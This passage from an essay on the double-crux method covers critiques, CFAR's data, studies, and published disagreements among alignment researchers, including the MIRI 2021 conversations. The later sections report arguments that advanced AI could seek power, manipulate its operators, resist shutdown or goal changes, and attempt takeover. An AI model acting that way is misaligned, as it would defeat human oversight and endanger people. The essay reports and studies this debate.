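### Asymmetry, strength and the 50 per cent line

Even when one person has a crux, the other may not share it. Lewis had bet money with the researcher Carl Shulman on whether MIRI was doing good research. Lewis expected to change his mind substantially about MIRI if he lost. He saw no reason why Shulman should do the same if Shulman lost, because Shulman's favourable view might depend on other evidence or might be harder to change.

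The same reader of the handbook chapter also sketched a logical reason to expect asymmetry. Suppose Ron supports a tax rise because he thinks inequality is too high, the rise would do little economic harm, and the government would spend the money well. If he needs all three beliefs to support the rise, each is a crux for him, but an opponent needs only one of them to be false. If she thinks all three are false, changing her mind about one still leaves her with two reasons to oppose the rise, so none of Ron's cruxes is a crux for her. They have a double crux only if she rejects exactly one of the three. The example of Ron comes from a member of CFAR's staff, who used it to argue that a typical belief has many cruxes. Lewis doubted that Ron needs all three beliefs, since someone who doesn't mind inequality might want higher taxes for another reason.

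One commenter suggested that Lewis had overlooked a kind of double crux. Most people would give up a belief if they met an overwhelming argument against it, so an argument they have never heard can be a crux for them. Lewis thought such arguments should be very rare on questions that divide experts, because the experts on the other side have usually heard them already. If one exists, the pair can look it up.

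People can also agree that something is evidence against a claim but disagree about how strong it is. Lewis thought the existence of evil was persuasive evidence against God, perhaps even decisive, but not strong enough to bring a reasonable person's credence close to zero. A convinced atheist might think it was strong enough. Both would agree that God probably doesn't exist and that evil is evidence of this, so they would have no claim that one affirms and the other denies unless they quantified the strength of the evidence.

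Lewis also argued that crossing 50 per cent usually matters little, because moving from 0.49 to 0.51 is much less important in practice than moving from 0.51 to near-certainty. Sabien's procedure allows for people who differ only in confidence. Lewis replied that it is hard to say exactly what would move someone from "almost certain" to "somewhat confident", and that if any change of credence counts as changing your mind, every consideration is a crux.

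CFAR replied that being a crux is a matter of degree. Something that would take you from 90 per cent to 10 is more of a crux than something that would take you to 60. The commenter who estimated that a third of beliefs have a main crux was using this looser sense, and said that a single point often carries 60 to 90 per cent of the weight. If one consideration supplied 80 per cent of Ana's log-odds of 2.5, losing it would leave her at a probability of 0.62. She would lose most of her confidence but still be above even odds. The consideration isn't a crux under the strict definition, but it would still be the sensible thing for her to discuss.

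Lewis thought this replaced cruxes with strong considerations, which already had an adequate name. I think his dilemma is less serious when there is a decision to make, because the decision determines which changes of credence matter. If Ana would fund a project only at a credence of 70 per cent or above, anything that would take her below 70 per cent is a crux for funding it.

Lewis also proposed a test. If giving up B would make you give up A, he reasoned, A can't be true unless B is, so your credence in A can't be higher than your credence in B. Someone who is 90 per cent sure that a tax rise is bad, and whose crux is that it would cause a recession, should be at least 90 per cent sure that it would cause one. He offered to bet, at five to one in CFAR's favour, that people who knew the technique would break this rule in more than a quarter of cases.

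The rule is too strict for cruxes as Sabien defined them. Suppose Ana's credence in A would be 0.95 if B were true and 0.4 if B were false, and her credence in B is 0.6. Her credence in A is then 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.73. This is higher than her credence in B, but she would still stop believing A if she learned that B was false. Lewis could therefore have won his bet even if everyone had named their cruxes correctly.

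### Whether good habits do the work

Lewis doubted that double crux deserved the credit when conversations went well. People who use it are supposed to be humble, curious and charitable, and two people like that will probably have a good conversation whatever method they use. He suspected that when someone criticised the search for a shared crux, its defenders responded by defending these virtues, which nobody disputes. A fair test would compare two groups with these virtues, only one of which looks for double cruxes. Lewis expected the group that doesn't look for them to do better.

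Sabien replied that the search is a way of teaching the virtues. Telling people to be open-minded hadn't worked, Sabien said, but people became more open-minded while looking for cruxes. In an informal comparison at one CFAR workshop, Tyre and Lauren Lee taught double crux to half of the participants, while Sabien taught the other half how truth-seeking conversations go wrong. Sabien reported that the double-crux half did noticeably better when they later tried to resolve disagreements. But Sabien's half had not learned to turn a disagreement into specific predictions, and Sabien thought this was the main lesson of the exercise. The result fits Tyre's view that most of the benefit comes from operationalising, and leaves open whether looking for a shared crux adds anything.

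Tyre conceded that he often found no double crux, made progress without one, and used one-sided methods of understanding another person's intuitions much more often. Tyre thought most of the value came from using individual moves in ordinary conversation, such as asking yourself what would change your mind. Tyre had seen double crux resolve disagreements completely, but most of the cases that came to mind were between CFAR staff, who knew the technique very well. Tyre was not convinced double crux was the best framework.

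Later in the exchange, Lewis argued that double crux could make people's reasoning worse. If careful thinkers base their views on many considerations, discovering that your view depends on one shaky claim should alarm you, because you may be giving that claim too much weight. Two people who agree that their disagreement depends on it, and then settle it, could end up agreeing with each other but further from the truth. Lewis advised them to check first whether experts also regard the claim as the central issue. One commenter who had watched people double crux had noticed a small effect in the opposite direction, in which rigid positions broke up into many separate beliefs once the conversation began. Neither Lewis nor the commenter had measured these effects.

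### What Lewis would do instead

Lewis thought that very good philosophers already had a better method, which he had seen them use:

1. They notice that their credences in a claim are far apart.
2. Each offers the considerations that seem strongest to them.
3. They rank these by how far their credences depend on each one, how much they disagree about it, and how likely either of them is to budge.
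4. They discuss them in that order, and move on when the next one looks more promising.

The ranking differs from a search for cruxes when a belief is important but hard to shift. Suppose two people disagree about euthanasia because one is a utilitarian, who judges acts by their consequences, and the other thinks some acts are wrong whatever their consequences. If changing moral theory would move one of them by 0.6, but a conversation has a 2 per cent chance of changing their theory, the expected movement is 0.012. A factual point that would move them by 0.15, with a 40 per cent chance of persuading them, has an expected movement of 0.06, which is five times as much. They should therefore talk about the factual point, even though the moral theory may be a double crux.

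This procedure does not require a shared crux, or any consideration that could change someone's mind by itself. Lewis also thought it gave people more realistic expectations, since philosophers usually hope to shift each other's confidence on one argument and don't expect to resolve everything.

Sabien thought the procedure was about 85 per cent the same as double crux, while Lewis put the overlap at 25 per cent, partly because Lewis meant the search for a shared crux and Sabien meant everything CFAR taught along with it. Sabien also objected to comparing a class of a few hours with the habits of people who have practised argument for years, and guessed that double crux could make a beginner about a quarter as good as they are. Lewis accepted that the pattern he admired was rare even among philosophers. His evidence for it was his own impression of conversations with people he respected,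 a kind of evidence he wouldn't accept from CFAR.

### Different standards of evidence, and answers in books

Double crux works best when both people would accept the same evidence as settling the question. If one trusts experiments and the other trusts scripture, their cruxes lead back to the question of what counts as a good reason, which they may have no shared way to answer. Some readers of Sabien's original essay doubted that any method could reliably resolve such disputes. One suggested asking what led each person to their standards, because those causes may include ordinary factual beliefs that the two can discuss.

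People with similar philosophies can run into the same difficulty. One reader had twice tried to double crux a practical question and ended up discussing how to add together different people's welfare. They couldn't get the method to work even though both participants were utilitarians. Others thought that tracing a dispute back to philosophy was a success, because the pair could stop arguing about things that would never change their minds. That is reasonable if the pair only want to locate their disagreement, but it doesn't help much if they have to decide what to do soon.

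The other objection is that neither person may know the answer, as in the earlier surgeon example. Lewis suspected that this problem is common, and that reading a book "surprisingly often" improves your beliefs faster than talking to someone who disagrees with you. When his philosophers run out of considerations they know well, they stop talking and go and read. A pair looking for a double crux could also go and read once they find one, but the procedure doesn't tell them to check the literature before choosing what to investigate.

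### Why the technique did not spread

Shortly before Lewis's critique, the LessWrong writer Raemon asked in *Musings on Double Crux (and “Productive Disagreement”)* (2017) why so few people used double crux. The technique had hardly spread beyond circles close to CFAR, and people seemed to learn it mainly by word of mouth.

Raemon noticed that people who met to practise often couldn't find anything suitable to disagree about. They already had similar beliefs, or realised as soon as they started talking that they had no strong opinion, or had differences in deep moral intuitions that they couldn't resolve in an evening. People disagreed plenty online, but they didn't trust each other enough there. Raemon also listed many skills that double crux seems to require, from noticing your own defensiveness to letting someone change their mind without losing face. Both people need these skills, and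 each needs to believe that the other has them. Lewis used this list as evidence for his view, since people with all those skills might not need double crux.

Raemon was most troubled that the people who should have been best at resolving disagreements still had persistent ones, such as the long dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky. Raemon proposed that when a public argument became heated, the participants should continue in private and then publish a short statement of what they had agreed on or worked out.

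Several readers had a simpler explanation: they had never seen it work. The closest thing to a public example was a blog post by Sarah Constantin that summarised a double crux with someone called Salvatier but didn't reproduce the conversation. Two people who had watched the conversation thought they had learned from it, though one noted that the speakers could have changed each other's minds without discussing anything the audience cared about. Lewis couldn't find a double crux in the summary, or in a written exchange that Raemon and another user published that October as a demonstration.

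Such conversations stay private for good reasons. People who change their minds in public give their critics something to use against them later, and the claims that persuade one listener may sound absurd or offensive to everyone else. Another reader thought suitable disagreements were just uncommon, because most either have an answer you can look up or depend so much on values that no fact would settle them. CFAR's supporters replied that the problems double crux was meant to solve came up all the time.

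### The evidence that it works

The most detailed figures come from CFAR's own classes. Participants paired off, chose something they disagreed about, and tried to double crux for about 20 minutes with staff available to help. Afterwards, 124 of them filled in a short questionnaire. They rated the value of the conversation at 7.8 out of 10 on average, and 49 per cent said they had found a double crux.

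CFAR also reported average ratings for several subgroups, and the rest of the table can be calculated from those by subtraction. "Easily" means that participants rated the ease of finding an interesting disagreement at 7 or more out of 10.

| Average value of the conversation | Found a double crux | Did not clearly find one |
|---|---|---|
| Found a disagreement easily | 8.35 (43 people) | 7.9 (43 people) |
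| Did not find one easily | 7.4 (18 people) | 6.8 (20 people) |

People who found a double crux rated their conversations about half a point higher. Those who easily found something interesting to disagree about rated theirs about a full point higher, so a good topic seems to have mattered more. The double crux may not have caused even the half-point difference, because people who enjoyed a conversation may have been more likely to say they had found one.

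The 49 per cent figure is also hard to reconcile with the later estimate of 5 per cent. Participants chose their own topics and answered right after a class that had told them what to look for. A reader of Sabien's handbook chapter suggested that an eager student and a respected instructor might persuade themselves they had found a crux when they hadn't. The CFAR commenter agreed this was plausible, but said the estimates of how often people have a crux already allowed for it. Those estimates also drew on later cases, including some in which the commenter had learned the facts and not updated as expected.

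Lewis thought even CFAR's own staff should give such evidence almost no weight. The people judging the technique had invented it, and the participants had often paid a lot of money and enjoyed the company. Their satisfaction was weak evidence, since complementary medicine also has many satisfied customers. He offered three-to-one odds that CFAR would produce no peer-reviewed research in psychology or a related field within two years. Sabien answered that sceptics were welcome to try a double crux with an instructor and publish the result, but nobody had taken up the offer. A few published examples would have illustrated the technique, but showing that it helps would require comparing it with other conversations.

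*Testing the efficacy of disagreement resolution techniques*, a proposal written before the 2020 US election, describes how to make that comparison. Participants would give probabilities for the answers to multiple-choice questions, and the experimenter would pair people who disagreed. Some pairs would get no advice, some would get general advice on disagreeing well, and others would take an online course in double crux. The general-advice group matters most because it addresses Lewis's point about good habits. After talking for at least half an hour, participants would give new probabilities and earn more money for more accurate ones.

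The experimenter would measure how far each person moved towards the truth, in bits. Someone whose probability for the correct answer rises from 0.2 to 0.5 has moved from odds of 1:4 to 1:1, a factor of four, which is two bits. The experimenter would separately measure how far each pair converged, since two people can converge on a wrong answer. Experienced users of double crux might also rate the conversations without knowing the results. If the course made no difference, their ratings would help show whether double crux didn't work or the course hadn't taught it.

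The pilot was planned for about 30 people per group. The proposal includes no results, and no controlled study of double crux between people seems to have appeared since.

The closest thing to one is *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which adapted double crux to supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisor. The study used 620 difficult exam questions on which two strong AI models disagreed and one of them was right. A weaker model judged the answer after reading their discussion. In the first version, the strong models debated, each defending its original answer throughout. In the second, they looked for the crux of their disagreement, and each could switch to the other's answer.

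| What the judge saw | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing from the strong models | 19.6 per cent |
| A debate between them | 49.2 per cent |
| Separate arguments from each, with no discussion | 57.0 per cent |
| A discussion aimed at finding the crux | 62.1 per cent |

The crux-seeking discussions did better than debate in 10 of 12 comparisons. The gain averaged 21 points with one pair of strong models but only 4 with the other, and with that second pair the judges did slightly better when they read separate arguments.

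It is also unclear how much of the gain came from looking for cruxes. The models in the crux-seeking version reached agreement at least 96 per cent of the time, and the judge almost always accepted what they agreed on. The debaters couldn't agree, because the rules didn't let them change their answers. To separate the effect of looking for cruxes from the effect of being allowed to change answers, Jiang and colleagues would have needed another version in which the models could change their answers but weren't told to look for a crux.

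## Cruxes that alignment researchers have published

Alignment researchers do not seem to have published a formal double-crux session. In *no77e's shortform*, no77e complained that not using the technique systematically in the 2021 MIRI conversations was a waste, since it might have shown concisely where the speakers disagreed and why. Researchers have, however, published written exchanges in which they look for cruxes, lists of one person's cruxes, interviews, and maps of how the disputed claims depend on each other.

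### Karnofsky and Soares on AI that does alignment research

The closest thing to a public double crux is a Slack exchange in late 2022 between Soares and Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Soares had criticised Karnofsky's essays on AI risk for leaving out a key difficulty. Karnofsky (2023) summarised their argument in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, and the two revised the summary until both were reasonably happy with it. They probably spent longer on the summary than on the conversation.

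They disagreed about whether developers could safely train an AI to do original alignment research. To make the question concrete, Karnofsky proposed a deliberately simple training process. Developers scale up GPT-3 about a thousandfold, until it can do the work, and then use around ten episodes of reward-based training to make it act exactly like a particular researcher, Alice. Both men agreed that a perfect imitation of Alice would be safe. If the process had at least a 20 per cent chance of producing a safe and powerful AI, Karnofsky would think that humanity might get lucky with its first powerful systems. If the chance was 10 per cent or less, he would think humanity needed a big advance, such as a much better understanding of what happens inside models.

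Soares thought the result would almost certainly be dangerous. He believed an AI can't do research far beyond its training data without picking up habits that serve almost any goal, such as gaining resources, removing obstacles and reconsidering what it is really trying to achieve. He also believed it would learn these habits much sooner than it learned to avoid obviously terrible actions in unfamiliar situations. People remove obstacles all the time, so the training data are full of examples. Alice's good behaviour reveals less about her motives. She doesn't murder strangers for their money, but neither would someone who secretly wanted to turn the world into paperclips, because murder would be a poor way to achieve that. An AI could therefore predict Alice well without learning why she behaves decently.

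Karnofsky doubted both claims but thought the one about research might be the more important crux. He could imagine an AI that did excellent alignment research while being "dumb in many ways" and reflecting little on its goals. If he came to agree with Soares that such research requires a lot of reflection, he would find it much less plausible that the AI would keep behaving well. Soares's argument needs both claims, so Soares would presumably have to drop it if the research turned out not to require that reflection. This makes the claim about research close to a double crux in Sabien's sense.

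However, it is a crux only for the narrow question. Soares was about 85 per cent confident in this difficulty, and said he was much more confident of catastrophe because there were many separate ways for things to go wrong. Refuting this argument would remove only one of them.

They also discussed what future evidence should change their views. Karnofsky thought Soares should update if an AI trained by roughly the methods of the time, and still silly in many ways, became the main contributor to a serious alignment paper. He counted a paper as serious if it reached the 20th percentile of a dozen or so existing works that he named. Karnofsky himself would update if AIs were fairly often lead authors of papers as interesting as the average one in *Science* or *Nature* but produced no serious alignment research. Soares was less hopeful about getting clear evidence, because he considered much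 of the work that gave other people hope "obviously hopeless". Karnofsky also recognized that if an AI wrote papers that impressed him but not Soares, each of them would think events had supported his own view.

Neither persuaded the other. Karnofsky learned of a plausible way alignment could be very hard that he hadn't considered, but he wasn't sure that his probability of catastrophe had changed. When he asked where Soares's confidence came from, Soares described playing both sides of an imaginary game, in which one player proposes a way for the AI to go wrong and the other names training data that would have prevented it. Karnofsky didn't trust Soares to have thought this through as well as Soares believed he had. They had identified their disagreement fairly precisely, but it depended partly on intuitions that Karnofsky couldn't check.

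### Why few such exchanges are public

Conjecture, an alignment start-up, tried to produce a series of these exchanges. At the end of 2022 it invited researchers from AI companies and other organisations to two-hour written discussions on private Slack channels, with a moderator where possible to help them find their cruxes. Participants could edit the transcript or veto its publication. Even so, many people who wanted to take part found their employers wouldn't let them state their positions publicly. OpenAI strongly advised one of its researchers not to publish a discussion that had already taken place. Conjecture said it would publish two others, one with Christiano and one with the researcher John Wentworth, and paused the project. Shah, who had also taken part, commented that DeepMind had not discouraged him from speaking and that his transcript just needed more editing.

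In the discussion with Christiano, Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture was pessimistic partly because he expected AI companies to race each other. Christiano predicted that between 5 and 50 per cent of total investment would go to alignment, and Alfour expected 1 to 5 per cent. Christiano guessed that Alfour would look at the spending and decide that most of it wasn't real alignment work, and Alfour agreed that this was what he had been trying to say. They disagreed about what counts as progress, so checking their forecasts against company budgets would have settled very little.

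Conjecture's recap of Alfour and Christiano's cruxes begins with Alfour's worry that a well-aligned system would become part of a larger system, including its tools and notes, that nobody had aligned. Christiano accepted in principle that an AI working with something as simple as pencil and paper could think in ways that the AI alone could not. He also agreed that few of the technical methods he had in mind would help with this problem.

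They also disagreed about warnings. Christiano expected failed takeover attempts or frightening laboratory demonstrations to persuade the leading companies to slow down. Alfour thought laboratory results wouldn't convince them, and that an AI in the real world wouldn't attempt a takeover until it was strong enough to succeed. A failed attempt would be evidence against Alfour's view. A long period without one would be harder to interpret, because the systems might be well behaved, too weak to try, or waiting.

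### One person's list of cruxes

People can also look for cruxes without an opponent. The EA Forum's *Crux* page gives the example of someone who works on AI safety because they expect transformative AI within a few decades. It cites Buck Shlegeris, who described his own cruxes to Stanford's effective altruism club in January 2020, while working at MIRI. He said how confident he was in each one, assuming the earlier ones were true.

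| Shlegeris's crux | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Human-level AI would radically change a world like today's | 95 per cent |
| It could plausibly arrive within 50 years, before anything else as disruptive | 60 per cent |
| Research done well in advance can help | 70 per cent |
| Developers will use good solutions if they have them | 70 per cent |
| His own research is the right kind | 50 per cent |

Multiplied together, these come to 14 per cent, which was somewhat lower than his actual enthusiasm for his work.

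Shlegeris set the 50-year limit in the second crux because he thought research could rarely improve an event so far in the future. If he learned that human-level AI was further away than that, he would rethink his career. To estimate when it might arrive, he used Laplace's rule of succession. The rule treats each year of AI research as a draw from an urn with an unknown proportion of winning balls, where every proportion is equally likely at the start. After n years without a win, the chance of winning next year is 1/(n + 2), and the chance of at least one win in the next m years is m/(n + m + 1). After 60 years of failure, this gives 1/62 for the next year and 50/111, or 45 per cent, for the next 50 years. Shlegeris rounded this to about 40 per cent.

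A student objected that a year was an arbitrary unit. Shlegeris replied that shorter steps make each draw less likely to win but also allow more draws, so the answer hardly changes. But if each draw stands for a year of one researcher's work, the median wait falls from about 60 years to ten or less, because far more people now work on AI. Shlegeris found it most convincing to count the talented young people who had set out to build human-level AI, and was about 70 per cent confident that day that it would arrive within 50 years. Laplace's rule doesn't determine what to count, so anyone who disagreed with his estimate would need to argue about that choice.

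### Whether a listed crux supports the belief

A person's crux for rejecting a view is called their true rejection, a term the EA Forum traces to Yudkowsky's 2008 essay. Critics often raise objections that are not their true rejection, and would still reject the view if those objections were fully answered. Similarly, the reasons people give for a belief can differ from the ones it depends on, and people may not notice, because a list of cruxes is a prediction of what would change its author's mind.

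When a student asked after the talk how he chose what to research, Shlegeris said he relied mostly on Soares's judgement. He had once had to choose between working for MIRI and working for Christiano. MIRI needed people good at functional programming, as he was, while Christiano needed people good at machine learning. He also reasoned that Yudkowsky, Soares and Christiano were all much smarter than he was, and that two of the three were at MIRI. His views had since moved towards Christiano's in many ways, but he stayed at MIRI because of his skills. Someone who argued with him only about his fifth crux, whether his research was the right kind, might have changed his opinion of MIRI's research without persuading him to leave.

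Two people who agree can have different cruxes. One reader of the talk agreed with Shlegeris that safety research is worthwhile, but largely because it trains people to solve later problems and earns them credibility with AI developers. Shlegeris had mentioned training people too, but called it a "lame" reason. Another reader doubted that early research could help much, because safety engineering usually depends on small details that nobody can see until the design exists. That objection counts against Shlegeris's third crux, but much less against the first reader's case, since people can learn skills and build a reputation while working on problems that turn out not to matter. Comparing Shlegeris's cruxes with the first reader's would not have produced a double crux.

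### Interviews with optimists and safety experts

Interviewers can ask people directly what would change their minds. In 2019, the research group AI Impacts interviewed Christiano, Shah, Hanson, the computer scientist Ernest Davis and the safety researcher Adam Gleave, all of whom were relatively optimistic about advanced AI. They all seemed to expect AI to develop without a sudden jump. Shah was optimistic mainly because he thought developers would probably fix problems as they came up, which Christiano and Gleave also mentioned. Christiano added in *Conversation with Paul Christiano* that any one problem is unlikely to reduce the expected value of the future by as much as 10 per cent, and that if one thing goes badly, something else may still prevent a catastrophe.

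Shah and Christiano said they could change their views based on evidence about how the relevant institutions handle safety problems, either from watching them solve some or from historical examples. The interviewer thought this was close to a major crux with MIRI, whose researchers expected developers to patch over a fault and redeploy the system. She suggested studying whether software companies had corrected faults when doing so cost them money in the short term. Economists or sociologists may be better placed than alignment researchers to answer that question.

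These optimists were still worried by ordinary standards. Shah put the chance that AI would be safe without extra intervention at about 90 per cent, leaving about a 10 per cent chance that it wouldn't be. Shah and Gleave also said they understood other people's views less well than they would like.

*Big Picture AI Safety* reports on interviews with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer asked what the first human-level AI would look like, how it might cause an existential catastrophe, what could prevent one, and what mistakes the safety community had made. Seven experts expected human-level AI to resemble the language models of the time, with some modifications, and four expected something quite different. Seven broadly accepted the story in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. Four thought a hard takeoff likely, and one thought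 it unlikely. The experts had no consensus about past mistakes. The mistakes they named included relying too much on theory, supporting the leading AI companies, and campaigning for a pause in AI development.

These counts are hard to interpret because not every topic came up in every interview, so someone missing from a count may have agreed, disagreed or never discussed it. The interviewer chose people partly for their diversity of opinion, and nobody from MIRI was available, although many of the others criticised it. The standard questions were about what people believed, not what would change their minds. The interviews therefore show where the field is divided, but finding cruxes would require a further question. Gleave came closest to naming a crux when he said it was uncertain whether skill at short tasks, such as solving a textbook problem, would carry over to long ones, such as writing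 the textbook.

### Maps of hypotheses

Unlike most lists of cruxes, *List of disagreements in AI safety*, a wiki page, shows how the questions depend on each other by placing each one under the larger question it helps to answer. In this scheme, the innermost questions are the cruxes, because their answers determine all the others. For example, Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about how much AI companies will share or trade parts of their systems. The answer depends on how many separate insights are needed to build AGI. If a handful would be enough, a company would have no need to share, and Hanson would agree with Yudkowsky.

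A nested list has to repeat any question that affects several others. On the wiki page, the question of what the first AGI will look like appears under both timelines and the probability of doom. A graph can show it once, with an arrow to everything it affects. Ben Cottier and Shah published a diagram of key hypotheses in 2019, and a later project, MTAIR, modelled AI risk as a graph of cruxes. The part on takeoff has four cruxes, including whether AI will improve itself in an accelerating loop, and whether its abilities would jump around human level even without such a loop. To use such a graph, two people start at the conclusion they dispute and follow the arrows backwards until they reach the claims that cause their disagreement.

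A shared cause also changes the probability that two dangers both occur. Suppose each danger has a probability of 0.9 if the first AGI pursues goals of its own and 0.1 if it doesn't, and you consider the two cases equally likely. Each danger then has a probability of 0.5. If the dangers were independent, the chance of both would be 0.25. Because they depend on the same claim, the chance is 0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.41.

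A graph is less helpful when a disagreement comes down to a difference in intuition, which the wiki page's author thought was common. The author was frustrated that people kept returning to the same few examples, such as the difference between humans and chimpanzees, and couldn't see how an outsider could make progress without access to Yudkowsky's or Christiano's brain.

### Finding disagreements in podcast transcripts

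Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for points of disagreement without asking the people involved. They used language models to analyse what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI between 2018 and 2026. The models extracted 1,943 conclusions and the stated and unstated premises behind them. The researchers then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments on the same topic, which let them match speakers who had never met.

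For existential risk, this produced 9,182 pairs of arguments, 82 per cent of which had contradictory conclusions. In each of these, the models looked for incompatible claims and separated "root" disagreements from those that would disappear if a root were resolved. If people disagreed equally often about every kind of premise, each kind's share of the root disagreements would match its share of the premises.

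| Kind of claim | Existential risk: premises | Existential risk: root disagreements | Jobs: premises | Jobs: root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% | 29.0% | 37.8% |
| What will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| What is true now | 38.6% | 19.0% | 33.8% | 7.5% |
| What is desirable | 16.6% | 11.1% | 15.8% | 6.7% |

Definitions account for the rest. Speakers on both topics disagreed disproportionately about causes and forecasts, and much less than expected about current facts or values. Disputes about AI companionship seemed to depend more on values and on what counts as a real relationship, but there were too few arguments to be sure.

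One of the pairs is Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable. Their root disagreements were about whether capabilities will grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, whether well-behaved AIs could make a catastrophic failure recoverable, and whether the historical pattern of inventing countermeasures to new technologies applies to failures that allow no second chance. Four other disagreements followed from the one about speed.

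These are good candidates for cruxes, but they meet only part of Sabien's definition. Koçak and colleagues used the models to judge whether resolving one disagreement would dissolve the others, but nobody asked LeCun whether he would become a pessimist if he expected capabilities to grow quickly. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments, which suggests that the arguments reflect what the speakers said but doesn't show what would change their minds. Koçak and colleagues caution that the reasons people express may differ from the private reasoning behind their opinions, and that a real conversation could remove some disagreements and reveal new ones.

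## The MIRI conversations of 2021

In the autumn of 2021, MIRI brought people from both sides of these disputes together in chat rooms. Ngo, Christiano, Shah and others argued with Yudkowsky, sometimes for hours at a time, about how hard alignment is and how sudden the arrival of powerful AI will be. They came to understand each other better and identified several points of disagreement, but hardly anyone reported changing their mind about the main questions.

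### How the conversations worked

Ngo and Yudkowsky began on 5 September, typing in blocks of about 90 minutes with a break for food. As moderator, Soares kept time, asked for a paraphrase when he suspected a misunderstanding, and suggested where to resume. Spectators could read along and comment during the breaks. Later participants included Shulman, Karnofsky and his colleague Ajeya Cotra, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk.

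Between sessions, Ngo summarised both positions in a shared document and Yudkowsky corrected the wording. When Ngo wrote that alignment techniques "will not be good enough", Yudkowsky objected to "will", because he was predicting failure only if people carried on as they were. Ngo added "on our current trajectory", and Yudkowsky accepted that.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI edited the logs, with formatting help from Matthew Graves, and posted them on LessWrong as *2021 MIRI Conversations*. They fixed typos and a few confusing sentences, and moved some messages so that replies followed questions. They also removed the names of people who did not want to be cited, but cut nothing else of substance. MIRI (2021) published the first takeoff log on 22 November, about ten weeks after the exchange. The last log, MIRI's *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), followed on 2 March. The whole series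 came to 198,846 words by LessWrong's count.

Yudkowsky later said that he had arrived with points to make while Ngo had come with questions, so he often seemed to be dodging Ngo's questions. He thought the discussion would have gone better if both had stated their positions first.

He also asked readers not to describe any one point as his "main" idea. He said he talks most about whatever the other person is stuck on, and would have talked about something else with different opponents. So the subject that takes up the most space in the logs may not be a crux for his pessimism.

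### Whether a useful AI has to be dangerous

Yudkowsky began by saying that once AGI exists, he expected it to take at best between three months and two years before too many groups could build a version that destroys the world. Someone would have to prevent that by using an early AGI to perform what he called a "pivotal act". His standard example was using an AI to build self-replicating nanomachines that melt every GPU, the type of chip that runs AI. He said he wasn't proposing this, and used it only to show how powerful the act would need to be.

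Ngo agreed with Yudkowsky that aligning an arbitrarily capable AI looked very difficult, but he was more hopeful because he thought AIs might do most of the alignment research before they could take over. Yudkowsky thought such research would require an AI to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail, which he considered even more dangerous than designing nanomachines. Ngo said this seemed like a crux for him.

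The argument then turned to what Yudkowsky calls "consequentialism". He uses the word for a system that searches through possible courses of events and picks actions that lead to outcomes it scores highly, not for the ethical theory. He thought that the ability to solve hard problems comes from this kind of search, and that the same search would work just as well for seizing power. He compared this to training an AI to drive red cars. You could ask it to refuse to drive blue ones, but if it was good at driving red cars, it would be able to drive blue ones too, even if it had never seen one.

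Ngo replied that people combine intelligence with the pursuit of power because of how they evolved. Their ancestors had to spend their days surviving rather than solving maths problems. They also inherited very little of their parents' knowledge through their genes, so each generation had to learn about the world again. Developers train AI systems under different pressures, and GPT-3 could do many reasoning tasks but showed little sign of pursuing goals. Ngo imagined an AI scientist that works brilliantly for a few days but loses track of what it is doing after a week, because nobody trained it to have a long-term memory. Yudkowsky answered that a limit in training might not remain a limit in the trained system. He gave the example of a language model trained on passages of about 380 tokens (short pieces of text) that could handle about 4,000.

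They came closest to agreeing about mathematics. Yudkowsky thought an AI might prove theorems that humans could not by memorising a huge number of shallow patterns, without becoming dangerous. He later said he was fine with the idea of an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, before the world ended, but he knew of no theorem whose proof would save the world.

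Yudkowsky then gave Ngo achance to predict his own reasons for considering science riskier than mathematics. Ngo guessed that people have to judge scientific results, whereas a computer can check a proof. Yudkowsky accepted this and gave two more reasons: a scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world, and designing an experiment is a kind of planning.

### Plans that work like lasers

In the second session, on 8 September, Ngo suggested a system that plans only for hypothetical situations. It would write down how to get from a given situation to a given goal, without trying to achieve anything itself. Yudkowsky agreed that this would be somewhat safer if anyone could build it, but said that someone could make it dangerous by changing one line of code to give it a description of the actual world as its hypothetical situation. He thought the danger came mainly from the work people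 wanted done, whichever system did it.

Ngo asked whether training could at least produce an AI that spent 99 per cent of its thinking on the task and 1 per cent on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that 1 per cent would be lethal in an AI that designs nanomachines, because that would be enough for the AI to complete a thought about how to kill its operators.

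Soares suspected that Ngo and Yudkowsky were talking past each other and suggested that Ngo paraphrase Yudkowsky's argument. Ngo wrote that an AI able to solve such difficult problems will need to search in a very general way, so people will find it hard to confine the search to safe areas. Yudkowsky objected to "will need to". He thought that someone who understood minds well enough could build an exception, but that the first AGI was unlikely to be one. Soares said the paraphrase had made him less worried about a misunderstanding.

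In his notes on this session, Soares compared an effective plan to a laser, because its actions all point the same way, as the light in a laser does. A plan to trade five oranges for two apples, and then the two apples for four oranges, fails this test because its steps work against each other and lose an orange. To hit a small, distant target through fog and mirrors, a plan also needs ways to refocus and redirect itself. But shutting an AI down is like scattering the beam, and changing its goals is like putting a mirror in the way. On this view, alignment researchers want a plan that corrects for every kind of interference except theirs. Yudkowsky called it a good analogy, and MIRI quotes it in its index of the conversations.

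The analogy explains why a strong planner might resist being switched off even if nobody had given it a wish to survive, but it doesn't show that anyone needs such a strong planner. Soares guessed that Ngo might accept the whole argument and still think that weaker systems could save the world. To test this, he asked Ngo to accept or correct a draft statement that Ngo put nearly all his effort into aligning "shallow" systems such as GPT-3 because he expected that to be mostly sufficient. Soares then wrote that he himself put almost no effort into those systems because he expected a sudden change once AI could make laser-like plans.

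This is close to a double crux, since each man's choice of research follows from his answer. But in a document dated 25 September, Ngo rejected the sharp division between shallow and deep systems. He thought they lay on a continuum, because an AI that memorises more and more patterns has to start understanding them at a higher level of abstraction.

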